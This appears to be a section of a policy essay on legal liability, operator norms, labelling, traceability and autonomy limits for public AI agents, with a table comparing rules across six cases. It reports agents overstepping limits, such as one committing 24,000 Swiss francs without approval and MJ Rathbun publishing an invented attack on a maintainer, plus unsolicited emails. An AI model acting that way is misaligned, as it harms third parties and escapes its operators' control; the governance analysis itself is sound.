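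Foreseeability is the main difficulty. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), discussing British negligence law, points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt, and the user may not have foreseen the harmful one. It expects negligence claims to become more relevant as the risks become better known. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that this has already happened, because published incidents put unauthorized and irreversible actions within what a deployer "knows or ought to know". If so, each well-known failure makes it easier to sue the next operator. MJ Rathbun's operator could have said in February 2026 that no agent had ever published such an attack, but that defense would be weaker for anyone who gives an agent the same freedom now.

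California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) also added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system, such as an agent's operator, from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else, and the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

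Europe has no equivalent. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive. A revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product from 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not damage to reputation, and it exempts free software developed outside a business.

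Defamation law fits the attack on Scott Shambaugh better. In the United States, a private person generally has to prove that someone published a false statement of fact about them, was at least negligent in doing so, and caused harm. Calling Shambaugh insecure is probably a protected opinion, but the article's invented details might not be. The operator told the agent to blog often and not ask for advice, then didn't read the article before it was published, which could be negligent. Leaving the article online after the complaints would make the operator look worse.

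No court seems to have ruled on an attack like this, but two disputes about chatbots had different outcomes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about refunds, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in Georgia ruled against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, partly because the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. Shambaugh would have a stronger case than the radio host, because the article about him was public and about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent.

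He would first have to identify the operator. A claimant can sue an unnamed person and ask the court to order a platform to hand over its records, but GitHub's records may not include a real name.

### Email, promotion and disclosure

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 (15 U.S.C. § 7701 et seq.), the US law on commercial email, lets businesses email strangers without asking first. Each message needs accurate sender information, an accurate subject line, a postal address and a working way to opt out. The sender has ten business days to act on an opt-out. Fines can exceed $50,000 per email, but ordinary recipients can't sue under the act.

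The act covers messages whose main purpose is to advertise or promote a product or service. That includes an iLands agent's offer to check an article for $20, but not the thank-you email to Rob Pike, which sold nothing. Offers like the agent's had to include a way to opt out, starting with the first message. iLands added its unsubscribe link after people complained, though earlier emails may have provided another way to opt out.

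Paid promotion has separate rules. Under the Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides (Title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 255), endorsers should disclose a connection to the seller that might affect how much weight people give their words. Since 2023 the Guides have also covered endorsers that only appear to be people, so they could apply to an agent's post. Whether they would have covered Truth Terminal is uncertain. The bot held a lot of GOAT while promoting the coin, but the tokens came from strangers hoping for publicity, and there was no ordinary seller. The stricter rules on promoting securities probably don't apply, because staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission said in February 2025 that typical memecoins aren't securities.

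California's 2018 bot disclosure law (Business and Professions Code, sections 17940 to 17943) prohibits using a bot to mislead a Californian about its artificial identity. It applies only if the purpose is to deceive that person about the content of a message in order to make a sale or influence a vote. ChaosGPT, Truth Terminal, MJ Rathbun, Lobstar Wilde and the agents of AI Village and iLands all presented themselves as AI, so probably none of them broke the law.

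The European Union imposes much broader duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The article requires companies that supply AI systems to make sure people know when they are dealing with one. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) explains that under the guidelines an agent must disclose both that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. If the supplier can't predict whether an agent will interact with people, it should design the agent to disclose this wherever such contact is possible.

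Suppliers must also put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated content. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave suppliers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026).

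The guidelines aren't binding, and they leave a gap for hobbyists. Open-source systems must comply, but someone who uses an AI system privately and not for work isn't a "deployer", so they don't have a deployer's duty to label deepfakes or AI-written news. It is less clear who must make an agent identify itself when a hobbyist assembles it from free parts.

### What a lawsuit would have to cost

Existing law therefore works fairly well when the loss is large and the culprit can be identified, but it does little about small harms, such as a wasted minute, or about anonymous operators. In the invented example of the operator's choice, dropping review earns the operator an extra $3,550 and costs other people $6,000. If the victims have a one in ten chance of finding the operator and winning in court, the award would have to exceed $35,500, almost six times the harm, to make reviewing the better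 choice for the operator. When small harms are spread over thousands of people, most victims won't try to sue.

### Norms for operators

The second position is that operators should restrain themselves. Its central principle, as Willison puts it, is that contacting a stranger should "remain a uniquely human decision". In its strongest form, it consists of five norms that an operator could adopt in an afternoon.

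Five rules would help. The operator gets consent before the agent contacts strangers, or at least approves each first message. A person reads anything the agent is about to publish about a named outsider. The agent's wallet or card has a spending cap that the agent can't change. The operator states honestly how autonomous the agent is, for example, "I wrote the goal, the agent chooses the recipients, and nobody reads its posts before they appear." A named person answers complaints and can stop the agent.

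Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a legal standard that includes a similar check. The agent would have to describe what it was about to do and wait for approval before any action that is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences. One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which an approval request would have prevented. He couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

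Such checks needn't take much time. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls by business customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 500 calls a day and asked only before the irreversible ones would interrupt its operator about four times. Public agents probably write to strangers more than four times a day. A person who has to approve every action may stop paying attention, which is a good reason to ask only about the risky ones.

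The EU guidelines set a useful standard for what counts as review, although they apply it to AI-written text on matters of public interest. According to DLA Piper, the reviewer needs enough competence, information and time to judge the text, and real authority to reject it. An operator who approves 200 emails in a minute wouldn't meet this standard.

A rule requiring operators to be honest about how autonomous their agents are would mainly help viewers and token buyers. It would be hard to enforce without logs, because operators benefit from misrepresenting an agent's autonomy when they are unlikely to be caught. Publishing the agent's instructions and approvals would make deception easier to detect.

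Norms work best on people with a reputation to protect. Sage changed its agents' instructions the day after Christmas, while MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator took six days to say anything. But the law can strengthen norms. When a court decides what ordinary care requires, it can consider what careful people in the same business normally do. If most operators capped their agents' spending and reviewed first messages, those who didn't would find it harder to defend themselves in court.

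### Labels and traceable operators

The third position is to act through the few companies that nearly all careless operators depend on, because those operators won't follow norms voluntarily. The companies could label agents, trace their operators and limit what agents send.

Labels are the most popular proposal. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* warns that people could mistake agents' likes and shares for real human opinion, and argues that labels would help people notice attempts to influence them. Labels are a reasonable response to covert manipulation, but the agents in the best-known cases were easy to spot. The email to Pike was signed "Claude Opus 4.5" and carried a notice that he was interacting with an AI system, and this labeling probably made him angrier.

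The duty to disclose who is behind an agent is more promising. An agent identifier could work like a car's license plate:

1. The operator registers the agent with an email provider, a code host or an agent platform, which checks the operator's identity.
2. The company attaches a code to everything the agent sends or publishes.
3. A recipient who objects reports the code, and the company forwards the complaint or pauses the agent.
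4. The operator's name stays private unless a court orders the company to reveal it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* argues for a more ambitious system that ties each agent to a legally responsible person in real time. Without it, the paper warns, neither the harm nor the value that agents produce will be attributed to an identifiable person.

Traceability would make ordinary liability much more effective. In the invented example, an operator with a 60% chance of having to pay for the full damage would do better to keep reviewing, even without an extra penalty. But traceability would require a database of who runs which agents, and such databases can leak. Moltbook exposed 35,000 email addresses within days of becoming famous.

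Yao would also require tamper-evident logs of prompts, tool calls and approvals. If the party that controls the logs can't produce them, a court could draw conclusions against it. This would have helped in the MJ Rathbun case, where only the operator had the full record and the main unanswered question is whether the operator ordered the attack.

Yao's view of who should be liable is harder to accept for agents that people run at home. The paper compares someone who gives an agent only a goal to a client who hires an independent contractor and is usually not liable for the contractor's methods. Liability would then tend to fall on the developer or deployer who let the agent act without limits. Applied strictly, this rule would reward an operator for telling an agent "you respond, dont ask me". Yao partly avoids the problem by making the operator's liability depend on how much autonomy they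 knowingly granted and which warning signs they ignored.

A better division would depend on who controls the agent. The makers of free software can't supervise thousands of strangers who may edit its code, so the operator should pay first. A company like iLands designs its agents' budgets and lets them send email, so it should pay before the hobbyist who created the agent. It can also set limits that no individual can, such as one unsolicited message per recipient per week across the whole platform, which would have reduced Jeff Sebo's 40 emails to one.

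### Limits on autonomy itself

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank AI systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, then how to use a tool, then which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code "beyond predefined constraints". They review 14 values, including privacy, safety and truthfulness, and conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control.

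*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) describes benefits of autonomy, such as more help with less effort, but reports no clear benefit from the highest level. Its main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) argues for a similar limit.

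The best argument for this position is that the other rules work only if an agent can't get around them. Sage's ban on unsolicited email, for example, worked only as long as its agents obeyed it. Buterin's warning about long gaps between human corrections also supports this position.

The definition concerns code, but the harm in the public cases came mostly from permissions. An agent that has an email account but can't program isn't fully autonomous in this sense, yet it could still send 300 false emails. By contrast, many programmers let an agent write and run code inside a restricted environment, where it does useful work without bothering anyone.

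The proposal's effect therefore depends largely on what "beyond predefined constraints" means. If agents may run code inside fixed limits, the proposal mostly requires limits that the agent can't change, which is sensible and fairly modest. A spending cap in the wallet is such a limit, but Summer Yue's instruction to ask before deleting email was not. If the proposal prohibits any agent that runs its own code, it would stop much harmless work.

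### The rules applied to six cases

The table gives a rough judgment of whether each rule would have prevented or reduced the harm. For Truth Terminal and Lobstar Wilde, the harm is token buyers' losses. ChaosGPT did very little damage, so a "yes" in its case means only that the rule would have led to fewer rude tweets.

| Rule | ChaosGPT | Truth Terminal | Pike email | MJ Rathbun | Lobstar Wilde | iLands | Cost to a harmless experiment |
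|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law alone | No | Unlikely | No | Only if someone finds the operator | Unlikely | Partly, through email law | None |
| Consent or approval before first contact | No | No | Yes | Perhaps, if it covers code submissions | No | Yes | Low, unless it needs strangers |
| Review of posts about named outsiders | Yes | No | No | Yes, unless the operator wanted the attack | No | No | Low |
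| Spending cap | No | No | No | No | Stops the gift, not the speculation | No | Very low |
| Honest statement of autonomy | No | A little | No | No | A little | A little | Very low |
| AI label | No | No | No | No | No | No | Very low |
| Traceable operator | Perhaps | No, already known | No, already known | Probably | No, already known | Little, company already known | Some loss of privacy |
| Platform-wide limit per recipient | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Low |
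| No agents that run their own code | Yes | Probably not | Probably | Yes | Probably | Unclear | High |

Requiring approval before an agent first contacts outsiders or posts about them does the most to protect people who never agreed to take part. It also disrupts projects little, because it applies only to those actions. Freysa's players, Alpha Arena's spectators and Neuro-sama's viewers had chosen to be there, so those projects could have run almost unchanged. AI Village would have lost some realism, and fundraising might have become harder.

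None of the rules would do much to protect token buyers. A spending cap would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's huge tip, but the tip cost Pash little and the publicity earned him far more. An operator who refused creator fees and gifts of tokens would lose the incentive to provoke trading, but strangers could still launch a coin in the agent's name. Slowing those launches would take rules for the sites where people launch and trade tokens.

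### Anonymous operators and software run at home

Rules for operators have little effect on someone who can't be found, and no authority can inspect every laptop that runs an open model. This objection is strongest against a ban on certain kinds of agents, because a hobbyist can download the parts and assemble a banned agent in private.

Rules for contact with other people are easier to enforce on agents that run at home. Such an agent can reach a stranger only through an online service, such as an email provider, a social network, a code host or a domain registrar. The agent MJ Rathbun needed GitHub to find Shambaugh, submit its code and post the link to its article. A service can restrict new accounts that nobody vouches for, wherever the model runs. Some operators would move to services without such restrictions, but their messages would then be easier to filter.

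Crypto is the main exception. Marino and Juels explain that users can avoid the controls at exchanges and stablecoin issuers by choosing lax companies or using services that hide where money came from. For agents with crypto wallets, a spending cap that the operator sets beforehand is therefore more useful than trying to recover the money afterward.

### Art and free expression

Some of these experiments were art or satire, and requiring a person to approve every sentence would have ruined them. Truth Terminal was interesting largely because Ayrey didn't make it respectable. In the United States, a law requiring private people to review an agent's posts before publication would also face a serious challenge under the First Amendment, which protects anonymous speech too. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets.

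The narrower rules mostly avoid this problem. They let an agent post anything to people who follow it, and require approval only before it approaches or writes about somebody who doesn't. An identifier that stays sealed until a court opens it also preserves more anonymity than a public register. The EU makes a similar allowance for deepfakes in evidently artistic or satirical works, where an artist can disclose the use of AI in the end credits or exhibition notes. But calling a project art shouldn't give an agent more right to message strangers. The Random Darknet Shopper's artists could defend their purchases, which included ecstasy, as part of a public debate, but they hadn't sent the drugs to anyone who didn't want them.

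### Rules as part of the show

A prohibition can also make a stunt more attractive, because the word "banned" makes a video title more appealing. Auto-GPT's web page warned that continuous mode was potentially dangerous, and ChaosGPT's operator recorded themselves using it.

Suppose a ban raises the unreviewed agent's attention income in the invented example by 20%, from $5,000 to $6,000. Keeping review would then be the better choice for the operator only if they had to pay at least about 76% of the damage to others, compared with 59% without the ban. A weakly enforced ban could therefore be worse than none. Caps and approval requests carry less of this risk because breaking a $50 spending limit would attract little attention.

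### What happened when platforms banned dangerous pranks

Platforms have already tried to restrict dangerous stunts performed for an audience. In January 2019, after it became popular to imitate the film *Bird Box* by doing things blindfolded, YouTube clarified that it prohibits challenges that can cause death and pranks that make people believe they are in serious physical danger. YouTube already had a rule against encouraging dangerous acts in 2017, when Pedro Ruiz died making a video for the site.

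It is hard to say how well the clearer rule worked, because nobody has a reliable count of dangerous pranks before and after it, and nobody can count the videos that people decided not to make. The rule gave YouTube a clear basis for removing videos and the income from them, which probably discouraged professionals who depended on their channels. It could do less to deter someone like Ruiz, who had about 300 subscribers and was hoping for a first success.

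Dangerous challenges also continued elsewhere. From 2021, videos on TikTok and other sites showed teenagers how to steal certain Kia and Hyundai cars with a USB cable. By February 2023, the US road safety agency had linked the trend to at least eight deaths. Platforms removed videos, but the cars remained easy to steal until the manufacturers changed their software. In 2024, the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurer-funded research group, found that theft claims were 53% lower for cars with the update.

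The comparison is a reason to put limits where the damage happens. A moderator can see a dangerous stunt in a video, but nobody can tell from an agent's post whether a person approved it. The agent's most harmful act may also be an email that never appears on the platform where the audience is watching. An email service can hold an unknown agent's first messages, and a wallet can refuse a large payment, without anyone having to notice the stunt first.
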